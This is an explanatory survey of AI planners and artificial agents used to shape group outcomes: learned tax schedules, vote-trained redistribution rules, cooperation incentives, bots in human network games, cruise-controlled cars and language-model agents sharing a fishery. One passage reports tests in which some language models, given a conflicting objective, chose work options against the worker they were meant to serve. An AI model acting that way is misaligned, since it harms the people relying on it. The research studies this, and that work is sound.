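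With ten agents, a simplified version of the US federal income tax often beat the Saez schedule on equality times productivity, so the 8.6% gain may overstate the planner's lead over the best conventional schedule. The learned taxes also scored highest on all four further maps, where water cut off half of the ten agents' world from the wood. On one of these maps, their lead over the US schedule on equality times productivity was not significant.

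Compared with no taxes, the 2020 planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so their product rose by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 = 1.31). This is an improvement if the goal is to maximize that product, but total output was highest without taxes.

The learned tax schedules look odd. In the four-agent economy of 2022, the highest rates fell on income between 39 and 160 coins, with low rates just below and just above that range. Zheng and colleagues write that the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules. But repeated runs in the same economy produced similar schedules, with a median distance of 0.15, compared with 0.57 for runs in different economies. The odd shapes are therefore probably a response to the economy rather than an accident of training.

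### Agents that time their income

The agents also learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. This works whenever the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins earned each year and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 50 + 50 = 100 coins. If it earns nothing in the first year and 200 coins in the second, it pays 50 + 10 = 60. If the two rates were swapped, earning unevenly would raise the total tax from 20 coins to 60. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues saw no such behaviour under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income.

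The planner was trained alongside agents that timed their income to reduce their tax, so its tax schedule already allowed for this behaviour. It lost more revenue as the practice spread but still collected more than the alternatives. The agents could not hide income, so the experiments cover only the timing of income and not tax evasion.

### From simulated workers to people

Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax schedule on paid online participants, who played in groups of four. They chose it from several that had done well in simulation. They cut its bracket thresholds to a third because people produced less than the trained agents. The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality times productivity, and it beat all three alternatives on inverse-income-weighted utility.

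The human game left out trading because none of the interfaces the researchers tried were usable enough. In the simulation, one agent's taxes affected another's income through trading, so the experiment did not test the planner's main advantage over Saez. People also behaved differently from the agents, often blocking one another's access to materials.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns more generally that such algorithms can settle on poor policies without any sign that something is wrong, and that their successes depend on accurate simulators. Similar results across runs do not show that the simulator is accurate, because every run uses the same one. A follow-up to the AI Economist, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), presents its work as a proof of concept and declines to endorse its learned policies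 for real use. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) reused the AI Economist's simulated economy to compare reinforcement learners with generative agents under different systems of government.

### Raising welfare without tracing its causes

COMA and the difference reward estimate what each agent contributed, but the tax planner is trained without such estimates. Its reward is the change in the whole group's welfare, and its update makes tax rates more likely if higher welfare followed them. It still has a credit assignment problem, because it has to learn which of seven rates, in which of ten years, affected welfare. There are 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, possible schedules for a single year, but this problem doesn't grow with the number of agents in the way that the number of possible subgroups does.

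The drawback is that the planner learns what raises welfare but not why. If welfare rises by 5% after the planner raises one rate, poorer agents may have received larger transfers, or builders may have bought more from them. The agents may also have become better at building for reasons unrelated to the tax. The planner's update is the same in each case. Zheng and colleagues discovered the effect of the top rates on material prices only by analysing the trained economy separately.

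A planner that has only learned a tax schedule has to train again when conditions change. In the divided maps, moving the two most skilled agents to the half with both materials changed whether the planner taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins more or less than low incomes. A planner that modeled the cause might predict this change. Tax planners' results also cannot show what any one agent contributed or who should be held responsible for a bad year.

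Rawat describes a related difference between economists, who mostly try to infer how the world works from data they cannot control, and reinforcement learning researchers, who mostly try to train agents to act well in a simulator they can rerun at will. The AI Economist could ignore causes because it had a billion steps of trial and error, whereas a government has only one economy and cannot rerun last year with a different tax.

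### A rule trained to win votes

Zheng and colleagues had to choose a welfare function before training. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead trained a planner to win the votes of the people it affected.

Their game resembles the public goods game with unequal starting points. Each round, one of four players receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, which is 10 or less. Players put any number of their coins into a fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among them. Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the other three each have 2 coins and put in both. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and three traditional rules divide it as follows. The last column gives the share of human players who preferred the learned rule to each traditional rule.

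| Rule | Basis for payment | Richer player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66% |
| Libertarian | Coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player gives up 5 coins and gets 2.5 back. In the experiments, richer players in very unequal groups contributed little under this rule, which left less for everyone.

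Training the planner required far too many games to use live players, so Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier sessions. Votes in those sessions depended mostly on a player's payout relative to their starting coins, so the simulated players voted on that basis. The planner then learned to maximise their votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among a wide range of rules. New human players then tried the learned rule and a rival for ten rounds each and voted on which to play again for money. Each rule's chance of selection equalled its share of the vote, so players had no reason to vote strategically.

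The learned rule rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute, as the liberal egalitarian rule does, but gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of theirs. Koster and colleagues gave the planner no memory of earlier rounds, so they could plot the whole rule on a two-dimensional chart, which makes the rule far easier to inspect than the AI Economist's tax schedules.

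Two further comparisons show what the human data added. A second planner was trained with simulated players that maximised only their own earnings. It learned to pay mostly the three poorer players, but when real people played, the richer players stopped contributing and the poorer players lost out too. The original rule won 57% of the votes against this one, though the two did about equally well when everyone started with the same amount. The AI Economist may have the same weakness, because its agents were also trained to maximise their own utility. Koster and colleagues also had 61 experienced players act as referees, paying them £2 for every vote they won, and the original rule beat them with 62% of the votes.

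### Majority approval is not welfare

A vote records which rule a player prefers but not how strongly. If a new rule gives three players 1 more coin each and takes 5 from the fourth, it can win 75% of the vote while lowering the total by 2 coins. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, the "tyranny of the majority", and suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's objective.

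The danger was limited in the game because the richer player could stop contributing, and the poorer majority needed those contributions. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection. The learned rule also balanced total earnings and equality well, so its popularity did not require worse results on conventional welfare measures. But its vote share against the liberal egalitarian rule fell as players' starting amounts became more unequal, from 64.5% when everyone started with 10 coins to 54.5% under moderate inequality and 47.4% in the most unequal groups, where the result was not significantly different from an even split.

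### Cooperation as a target

Planners in social dilemmas often aim for a high rate of cooperation at the lowest cost. In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025) conclude that this doesn't maximise welfare, which they define as the players' total payoff minus the planner's spending. They find that the reward per player that is best for welfare differs substantially from the cheapest one that achieves a given level of cooperation.

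In their basic model, N players copy more successful players, and a planner adds a reward θ to the payoff of each cooperator. The smallest reward that keeps the long-run frequency of cooperation at ω or above is

θ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / (β(N − 1)) − δ,

where β measures how strongly players favour successful strategies, and δ is the payoff from cooperating minus the payoff from defecting, which is negative. Take 100 players, β = 1, and a game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2. A reward of 1.02 then produces 50% cooperation and 1.07 produces 99%. This formula describes the cheapest reward, but says nothing about whether the money is well spent.

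A simpler example shows why the targets lead to different choices. Suppose each cooperator adds 1 to the total payoff before any rewards. A reward of 1 per cooperator gets 90 of 100 players to cooperate and costs 90 in total, while a reward of 2 gets all 100 to cooperate and costs 200. If the whole reward reaches the players, it is a transfer and cancels out of welfare. Welfare is then 90 with the smaller reward and 100 with the larger, so minimising cost selects the worse option. If administration uses up another 0.2 for every unit paid, welfare is 90 − 18 = 72 with the smaller reward and 100 − 40 = 60 with the larger, so maximising cooperation selects the worse option.

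The size of the gap in Nguyen and colleagues' formula is harder to interpret. For populations where anyone can meet anyone, the formula adds up welfare only until cooperators or defectors have taken over, so slow transitions tend to score higher. With 100 players and no administrative loss, a reward that produces 50% cooperation scores about two-thirds higher than a very large reward that makes cooperation almost certain. Counting welfare after the transition as well would reverse this ranking. The case for targeting welfare directly is sound, but it rests more on the accounting than on these numbers.

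### Payments that can shrink to nothing

A planner has to maintain some rewards to sustain cooperation, but it can phase out others. *Deep mechanism design* notes that social dilemmas over a shared resource often have several equilibria when players don't know how long the game will last. Everyone shows restraint in some of these equilibria and overuses the resource in others. The planner then only has to move the group from a bad equilibrium to a good one.

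Stag Hunt is the simplest example. Two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag. Anyone who hunts hare gets 3, and anyone who hunts the stag alone gets 0. If the planner promises 4 to a lone stag hunter, a hunter gets 4 for hunting the stag and 3 for hunting hare, whatever the other does. Once both hunt the stag, the planner pays nothing.

How much the planner pays along the way depends on how quickly the hunters learn. A learner's regret is the difference between what it would have earned by always taking the best single action and what it actually earned. Many standard algorithms guarantee that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Suppose it is at most 2√T after T rounds. Each hare hunt adds 1 to the learner's regret, so over 10,000 rounds it can hunt hare at most 200 times. With two learners, the planner pays 4 in at most 400 rounds, which averages at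 most 0.16 per round. Over a million rounds, the average is at most 0.016.

The promised amount also can't be too large. If it were 6, the hunters could take turns hunting the stag alone and collect 3 + 6 = 9 between them instead of 8.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the planner cannot phase out rewards for cooperating. If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1, the planner has to reward each cooperator with more than 1 in every round, or keep a penalty in place for anyone who defects, as Baumann and colleagues' planner did.

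### Language models as tax planners

Recent planners use language models instead of networks trained from scratch. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models play both the workers and the planner. The planner sets tax rates, and the workers adapt to them over a simulated tax year. The results are then added to the planner's prompt, and it proposes new rates without any change to the model itself. This planner reached about the same social welfare as the Saez formula. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, including Saez, by raising equality without much loss of productivity.

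The two results need not conflict. The AI Economist showed how much the Saez benchmark depends on the elasticity it is given, so "better than Saez" can mean different things in different simulations. Language models' training data also includes writing about tax policy, so it is hard to tell whether a planner found a good schedule from the simulated results or would have proposed a similar one without them.

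### Taxing income earned through an AI agent

The Saez formula and the AI Economist both assume that workers choose how much to work in their own interest. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) examines what happens when an AI agent makes that choice for them, for example by picking shifts on a work platform.

Suppose a worker earns 20 an hour and keeps 14 after tax. A worker who chooses freely stops when another hour of free time is worth 14. If a slightly higher tax leads this worker to drop an hour, the lost pay and the extra free time cancel out, leaving only the effects of the tax paid and how it is spent. If an agent has instead pushed the worker until an hour of free time is worth 18, dropping an hour makes the worker better off by 4. If the agent found too little work and the hour is worth only 10, dropping it makes the worker worse off by 4. The tax office sees taxable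 income fall by 20 in all three cases.

Zhang and colleagues call such income "welfare-opaque". They prove that the same tax reform can affect welfare differently in two economies with identical income data and identical responses to the tax. They add a term to the optimal-tax condition for the gap between what the agent does and what the worker would want. A higher rate has an added benefit where agents overwork people and an added harm where agents find them too little work. A government would need some record of how the agents decide, though even rough limits on the gap would narrow the range of effects a reform could have.

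To see whether real models differ in this way, Zhang and colleagues ran 4,500 tests in which five language models chose among options with different hours, incomes and levels of fatigue, each with a score representing the worker's interest. When told to serve the worker faithfully, the models always picked the highest-scoring option. When also given a conflicting objective, Claude mostly kept to the best option, GLM mostly chose options below it, GPT-mini mostly chose options above it, and Qwen did both. The researchers designed the scores themselves, so the tests provide little evidence about harm to actual workers. They do suggest that a tax planner would need to know which model people use, and what its operator has told it to do, before inferring welfare from income.

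## Changing a few members to move the whole group

Taxes and redistribution rules apply to everyone in a population. It may be easier to change a few members and let the rest adjust, but this works only if the change affects which choice is best for the rest. In the public goods game, one member's generosity does not change the others' incentives. In Stag Hunt, however, if one hunter is certain to hunt the stag, the other does better by hunting it too.

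### Guiding one agent

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study games that have several equilibria, as Stag Hunt does. They guide a single agent so that the whole group settles on a preferred one. In their illustration, two companies share a warehouse, and each can organise its robots to save space or to move goods quickly. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second:

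| | B saves space | B goes for speed |
|---|---|---|
| A saves space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| A goes for speed | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

Both companies saving space is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing speed. If B thinks A will save space with probability p, B's expected payoff is 9p + 3(1 − p) from saving space and 6p + 5(1 − p) from speed, so saving space is better when p exceeds 0.4. Someone who can get A to save space can therefore get B to do the same without having to influence B directly.

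To analyse such cases, Liu and colleagues draw the game as a multi-agent influence diagram. Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events and signals, and diamonds for payoffs, with arrows showing what each depends on. From this diagram they derive a simpler graph that contains only the decisions. An arrow from one decision to another means that an agent must know how others will make the first to make the second well. In the warehouse game the arrows run both ways, so when the two companies learn separately, each one's best choice keeps changing as the other learns. Guidance for A is meant to remove one of the arrows, so that A can settle its choice and B can respond.

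The guidance has to be fairly strong. When B chooses speed, A earns 2 more from speed than from saving space. Any bonus above 2 for saving space makes it A's best choice whatever B does, but with a bonus of 1, A's best choice would still depend on B. As in Stag Hunt, the bonus can stop once B has also switched to saving space.

In learning agents, the guidance comes from a *pre-policy*, an extra neural network attached to the chosen agent. It takes in what the agent observes and how well the agent is meeting a secondary goal, and feeds a signal into the agent's own network. The chosen agent is trained on the team's task reward plus a reward for the secondary goal, while the other agents are trained on the task reward alone. The secondary goal must not conflict with the task, because it is meant to select among solutions that are equally good for the team.

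Liu and colleagues measure the effect of the guidance as

P(U = u* | do(σ)) − P(U = u*),

where U is the total of the task and secondary rewards, u* is its desired value, and do(σ) means that someone imposes the guidance σ from outside. They prove that, under technical conditions, some choice of guidance maximises this effect and some choice does not make the desired outcome less likely. Doing nothing already satisfies the latter condition, so the proof does not guarantee an improvement.

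In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, three agents in a simulated particle environment had to cover three landmarks without colliding. There are six equally good ways to divide the landmarks, and agents that learn separately have trouble settling on one. Rewarding one agent for approaching a particular landmark left only two of these ways. With this added reward, agents that learned independently did about as well as agents trained with VDN, which adds up individual values.

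The other test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Skilled players rely on conventions such as "5 Save", which gives priority to hints about a partner's fives because the deck has only one five of each colour. Liu and colleagues guided one of two players by penalising it whenever it gave some other hint while its partner held a five that nobody had pointed out. The pair followed the convention, and independent learners again matched or beat centrally trained ones. With the extra reward but no pre-policy, the guided agent still pursued the secondary goal, but the team did notably worse at the main task. Guiding every agent worked about as well for the main task but often missed the secondary goal.

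Liu and colleagues built a human convention only into the guided teams' training, so it is unsurprising that only those teams followed it. The guided agent also made up half of a two-player group or a third of a three-agent group. They picked that agent by hand, and their results do not show how far its influence would reach in a large group.

### Why a minimum share is needed

Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, calculate how many agents a planner has to change in a larger population. Their agents meet at random in pairs and choose A or B. Two agents that choose A get 4 each, and two that choose B get 2 each. If one chooses A and the other B, the first gets 0 and the second gets 3. Everyone does best if all choose A, but A is risky. If a fraction x of the population chooses A, an agent's expected payoff is 4x from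 A and 2 + x from B, so A is better only when x is above two-thirds.

Agents revise their choices one at a time. Each picks the better action given the current mix, except for occasional mistakes. The planner cannot change the payoffs or dictate actions, but it can make some agents less cautious. An agent with risk parameter β values an uncertain payoff Z at

(1/β) log E[exp(βZ)].

At β = 0 this is the ordinary average, and a higher β gives more weight to good outcomes. Raising an agent's β from 0 to 2 makes it prefer A once slightly more than 2% of the population chooses A.

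Suppose the planner does this to 34 of 100 agents, and they all choose A while the other 66 choose B. The unmodified agents will switch to A once 67 agents are choosing it, which takes 33 mistakes. If everyone is choosing A, it takes 34 mistakes to bring the number down to 66, where the unmodified agents go back to B. When mistakes are very rare, the population spends nearly all its time in the state that is harder to leave, which here is everyone choosing A. With 33 modified agents, it takes 34 mistakes to go either way, so neither state is harder to leave.

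In general, if unmodified agents switch when a fraction τ of a large population chooses A, and τ is more than half, the planner has to modify a share greater than 2τ − 1, which is one-third here. Changing each agent more strongly cannot make up for changing too few, because even the most strongly modified agent can only choose A. With 20 modified agents, the others are always 47 mistakes away from switching. The change also has to be strong enough that modified agents prefer A when less than half the population chooses it. Otherwise, no share of them is enough.

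Changing too few agents can be worse than changing none:

| Agents modified | Long-run outcome | Modified agents get | Others get | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | everyone chooses B | – | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 20 | only modified agents choose A | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.92 |
| 34 | everyone chooses A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

The average payoff falls by only 4% with 20 modified agents, but those agents lose more than half of theirs while the others gain slightly. If the modified agents had separate owners, those owners would have good reason to withdraw.

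Adding new agents is less efficient than modifying existing ones, because every original agent still needs persuading. Mohammadi and colleagues calculate that a planner would have to either modify 34 of the original 100 agents or add 51 risk-seeking ones.

They don't estimate how long the change takes. With 34 modified agents, 33 mistakes must still accumulate faster than best responses undo them, and if mistakes are rare, that could take longer than any real system runs. With 67 modified agents, the rest would follow as soon as those 67 had switched. A planner who needs a quick change may therefore have to modify about twice the minimum share. The threshold would also differ for agents that copy the majority for other reasons, as language models sometimes do.

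### AI members in a public goods game

In a social dilemma, adding unconditional cooperators never makes the others' payoff from cooperating higher than their payoff from defecting. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) shows this in a simulation of 1,024 players who interact in groups of five. A player who contributes puts 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by r and split equally among the group. The contributor gets back r/5 from that contribution, which is more than the 1 they put in only if r is above 5. Each player has a fixed probability of contributing. Over 10,000 generations, players with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves, with occasional random changes.

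Hintze and Adami replaced a fraction ρ of each player's four neighbours with AI agents and compared three policies:

- **Agents always contribute.** The players' behaviour did not change. A player receives its share of the agents' contributions whether or not it contributes, so the threshold stays at 5. Overall cooperation rose only because the agents themselves cooperated.
- **Players control the agents.** Each player could also evolve how often its AI neighbours contributed. Players came to make the agents contribute while keeping their own money, because the agents bore the cost. The threshold again stayed at 5.
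- **Agents copy the player.** If the player contributes, so do its AI neighbours, and if it does not, neither do they. This lowered the threshold, and the more agents there were, the further it fell.

Players who controlled the agents exploited them, but they needed no higher return to start cooperating than they had without AI. The Brighter Side of News nevertheless wrote, in *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, that letting people control the agents "backfired".

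Copying works because it gives each player control over more than its own contribution. A player with four neighbours, of whom a fraction ρ are copying agents, moves 1 + 4ρ contributions by its choice, and gets back r/5 from each. For k neighbours, contributing pays when

r ≥ (k + 1) / (ρk + 1).

If half the neighbours copy, the threshold drops from 5 to 1.67. In the four-player public goods game described at the start, one copying agent would raise a player's return on each unit from 0.5 to 1, the break-even point, and two would raise it to 1.5.

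The model makes copying look easier than it would be in practice. All the agents in a game copy the same player, immediately and without error. If a group of five contains two people and three agents, and each agent copies one of the people at random, each person moves 1.5 agents on average instead of 3, and the threshold rises from 1.25 to 2. The simulation also leaves out the agents' own payoffs. An owner who paid for its agent's contributions would save money by switching the copying off, so the policy would probably need a rule that owners cannot evade.

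Real agents would also have to copy people's earlier actions, which makes copying a form of reciprocity in repeated games. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found that whether reciprocity survives can depend on how quickly members learn. They simulated 2,500 selfish learners, each playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with all the others. A strategy consists of two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after a partner cooperates, and q, the chance of cooperating after a partner defects. Cooperating lowers a learner's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Each additional act of cooperation earns the learner b(p − q) on average in return, where p and q are the partner's, so cooperating is worthwhile when the partner's p − q exceeds c/b.

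With b = 1 and c = 0.5, a population in which everyone learned at the same rate ended in constant defection. When the rates varied from 0.01 to 0.39 around the same average of 0.2, the population reached a strategy that almost always returned cooperation and forgave about half of all defections, with payoffs close to the best possible. Learners in both populations soon stopped forgiving defection, but by then slow learners still had much of their initial willingness to return cooperation, so cooperating with them gave the others higher payoffs. A designer might be able to use this by slowing some learners down. Wolfe and Plotkin varied the rates across the whole population, though, so the result does not show how many slow learners would be enough.

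### Noisy bots in a colouring game

People may not respond to incentives as simulated players do. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested how a few artificial members influence groups of people. They put 4,000 online participants into 230 networks of 20 positions each. Everyone chose one of three colours and could change it at any time, and the goal was for no two neighbours to have the same colour. Participants saw only their own neighbours. They had five minutes and earned more if the whole network finished sooner, so their interests were aligned.

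Even so, groups often got stuck. A player might already have the colour least common among its neighbours and still clash with one of them, and nobody could improve matters by changing alone. The two guards at the gate and the tower were stuck in the same way. To get out, someone has to make a move that looks worse.

In 180 of the networks, Shirado and Christakis replaced three of the 20 people with simple programs, or bots. The bots normally picked whichever colour reduced their own clashes, but in some versions they chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied the bots' positions, placing them where they had many neighbours, where they had few, or at random.

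Only one of the nine combinations, centrally placed bots with 10% noise, clearly beat the all-human groups. It cut the median solution time from 232 seconds to 103, and 17 of 20 groups finished in time, compared with 20 of 30 without bots. Bots with no noise reduced the number of clashes but made the unresolvable ones last longer. Bots with 30% noise created too many new clashes. The 10% bots also affected people not connected to them, because the bots' neighbours changed colours more readily, which helped free other parts of the network.

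The evidence for this particular combination is moderate. Its p-value was 0.015, which would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons, but a broader statistical model also supported the result. Shirado and Christakis strengthened the evidence with a further experiment, in which 340 new participants who knew that bots were present solved another 20 networks about as quickly as the earlier groups.

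The bots needed no knowledge of the whole network, yet they helped about as much as fixing three central positions at colours taken from a known solution. They were most useful on networks with few solutions, where groups had the most trouble on their own. But participants became less satisfied with their partners as the bots became noisier, which could matter in a group that people are free to leave.

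### Choosing who interacts with whom

The same researchers then tried bots in a social dilemma. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), groups of 16 people played 30 rounds on a network. Cooperating cost a player 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents, and players had to treat all their neighbours alike. In every round, some people could make or break a connection. In most groups, each person started with a connection to one bot.

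Without bots, cooperation fell from 65% to 36%. Bots that always cooperated made no real difference, which agrees with Hintze and Adami's simulation. Bots that copied their human neighbour's previous move made no real difference either, but this doesn't contradict the simulation, because there were too few of them to make cooperation profitable. A typical player had five or six neighbours and so paid about 27 cents to cooperate, while a single copying bot returned 10 cents in the next round. Self-interested players would have had reason to cooperate only if more than half of their neighbours copied them.

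What did help was changing the network. Bots that gave people the option of cutting a tie with a defector raised cooperation from 60% to 79%, whereas bots that offered new ties with cooperators, even to defectors, saw it collapse. The table compares these results with those of a learned planner, which McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, tested in a similar game:

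| Experiment | Intervention | Cooperation at start | At end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirado and Christakis | none | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| | bots offer random changes | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| | bots offer ties with cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| | bots offer to cut ties with defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |
| McKee and colleagues | ties never change | 69.5% | 42.8% |
| | random recommendations | 69.5% | 57.0% |
| | rule that clusters cooperators | 69.5% | 61.2% |
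| | learned planner | 69.5% | 77.7% |

The starting figure for McKee and colleagues is the average over all their groups. They trained their planner, a graph neural network, on simulated players, then tested it on 13 groups of 16 people over 15 rounds. After each round, the planner had data on who had cooperated and could recommend ties to make or break, which people could accept or reject. Like the bots, it acts on a few ties at a time instead of changing everyone's payoffs.

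The planner almost always recommended ties between cooperators and the removal of ties between defectors. Early on it often connected defectors with cooperators, but later it became more protective of the cooperators. This produced a well-connected core almost entirely of cooperators, with defectors typically at the edge among small groups of cooperating neighbours.

Connecting defectors with cooperators worked here, which is surprising because it failed badly with the bots. One likely explanation is that the planner also removed defectors' other ties. Analysing individual choices, Shirado and Christakis found that people were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, but less likely when they had more neighbours. The bots only added ties, which raised the cost of cooperating for the defector and exposed the cooperator to exploitation. The planner placed defectors among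 a few cooperators, so it cost them little to cooperate in return.

McKee and colleagues also found that defectors under the planner always earned at least as much on average as cooperators. The planner therefore cannot have succeeded by making defection unprofitable, as the copying agents do in simulation. People seem to have cooperated because those around them did, and a model in which players respond only to payoffs would not capture this effect.

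Here too, a high cooperation rate need not mean high welfare, because a network in which everyone cooperates would still earn very little if it had only one tie left. Shirado and Christakis's tie-cutting bots reduced the number of ties at first, but by the last round their networks had about as many as the networks without bots. The learned planner's groups ended with high earnings and little inequality compared with the other groups, so their cooperation was not just a result of cutting people off.

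### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities, carmakers and public agencies, put 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. It was trying to influence the other drivers, who had not signed up for the experiment. Dense traffic tends to form stop-and-go waves, in which one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and eventually cars far behind stop for no visible reason. The modified cruise control was designed to keep a steadier speed and leave enough space to absorb these waves, so that the drivers behind would not have to brake as hard.

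The benefit to other drivers is a marginal contribution, equal to their fuel use without the modified cars minus their fuel use with them. The researchers had no fuel readings from other people's cars, so they tracked the vehicles on a stretch of the road with overhead cameras, calculated each one's speed and acceleration, and used an energy model to estimate the fuel it burned. They also couldn't observe the same traffic without the modified cars, so they compared cars close behind a modified one with cars further away. The closer cars appeared to use less fuel, and in an early analysis the researchers estimated a saving of 15% to 20% around the modified cars.

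This figure could be wrong for several reasons. Small errors in a car's position become larger errors in its acceleration, on which the fuel estimate depends heavily. The comparison also assumes that the two sets of cars would otherwise have used the same amount of fuel. If the modified cars happened to be in smoother traffic and would have used 5% less fuel anyway, a measured saving of 15% would mean a true saving of only about 10%. The measured saving could also be too small, because cars further back may have benefited too.

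The researchers also couldn't rerun the same morning without the modified cars, as Moghaddasi could rerun a simulated fire. Weather, crashes and the number of commuters change from day to day, so comparing days is unreliable. The test is reasonable evidence that a few cars can smooth the traffic immediately behind them. The fuel saved across the whole road is much less certain, and the local figure of 15% to 20% can't be assumed to apply to every driver on it.

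### When people know that AI is involved

Other drivers on Interstate 24 could respond to a modified car without knowing what it was. In other settings, people's beliefs about artificial members may reduce the benefit. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, found that even the possibility of AI use can reduce cooperation. Participants played a four-person public goods game with 20 tokens each. Giving a token cost the giver 0.6 and raised the group's total by 0.6.

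No one in the two main conditions was allowed to use AI. In one, the same ban applied to the whole group. In the other, participants knew that it did not apply to every member, so some of the others might be getting advice from AI. Those participants gave 7.39 tokens on average, compared with 9.53 under the general ban, a drop of 22%. (The paper reports 29%, which comes from dividing by the lower figure.)

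The participants also played a weakest-link game, in which the group's return depends on the member who puts in the least effort. Effort fell by 18%, from 12.62 hours to 10.4, although Atella-Suri and Kube had expected that AI advice might help by making others more likely to recognise that high effort pays if everyone chooses it.

When asked how they would respond to each possible contribution by the others, about as many people as before were conditional cooperators, willing to match what others gave. But they expected less effort from the others in the weakest-link game, and in both games they felt more distant from members who might use AI. The harm therefore seems to come largely from pessimism, which experience could correct or confirm. Each participant played each game only once, so the experiment cannot show which would happen.

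People may also treat an artificial partner worse than a human one. Atella-Suri and Kube cite earlier social-dilemma experiments in which people cooperated less with artificial agents. They also cite a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which participants cooperated more with bots than with human partners until they learned that those partners were bots. In another study they cite, adding automated co-workers to teams reduced trust, effort and performance, even when the automated agent did the job better than the people.

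Yet Shirado and Christakis found that both the noisy bots and the tie-cutting bots worked just as well when people knew about them. Distrust may have mattered less because neither kind of bot depended on people's goodwill. A neighbour's change of colour creates a clash, and a chance to leave a defector is useful, whether it comes from a person or a bot. Disclosure could do more to weaken the effect of a bot that relies on people to return its cooperation. Both bot experiments also took place before chatbots were in wide use, and people may now expect different things from a partner they know to be artificial.

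## Language-model agents that share a limited resource

The agents in the apple game learned from rewards over thousands of episodes. A language-model agent usually has no training in the situation it faces. It acts on a written description and what the model learned earlier, so whoever runs the group can change how the agent behaves by changing a sentence in the description. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation that tests whether such agents can sustain a shared resource.

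In its best-known version, five copies of one model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

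A full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12, the stock falls from 100 to 80 to 40 and runs out in the third month. At 11 each, it lasts one month longer. Restraint also poses a social dilemma, because an agent that leaves a ton in a depleted lake adds two tons to next month's stock but gets back only 0.4 if all five agents share them equally.

Across the three versions, GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The other eight models in the main comparison never did, and most of them used up the resource in the first month. Without communication, the better models overused the resource by 22% more. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

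Piatti and colleagues also tried universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. It added four months to the average survival time. But the sentence they gave the agents also stated the sustainable limit, which many models could not work out themselves. When asked to choose a harvest on their own, these models picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Some of the improvement may therefore come from being told the limit rather than from the moral principle. Giving some agents only the principle and others only the limit would separate the two effects.

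### Newer models on the same lake

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version, the easiest of the three. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months in all three runs. Five copies of the smaller GPT-4o-mini each took 20 tons in the first month and emptied the lake before they could talk. With the universalization sentence, they lasted the full year and caught the maximum possible.

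Mixed groups were less predictable than groups of identical agents. Five DeepSeek-V3 agents survived every run, as did five GPT-4-turbo agents. Replacing one of the five with the weaker GPT-4o-mini did not change this for DeepSeek-V3, but it shortened the GPT-4-turbo group's average survival by more than eight months, to 3.7 months. The harm an agent does to a group therefore depends on how well the others cope with its mistakes, which tests of identical agents cannot measure.

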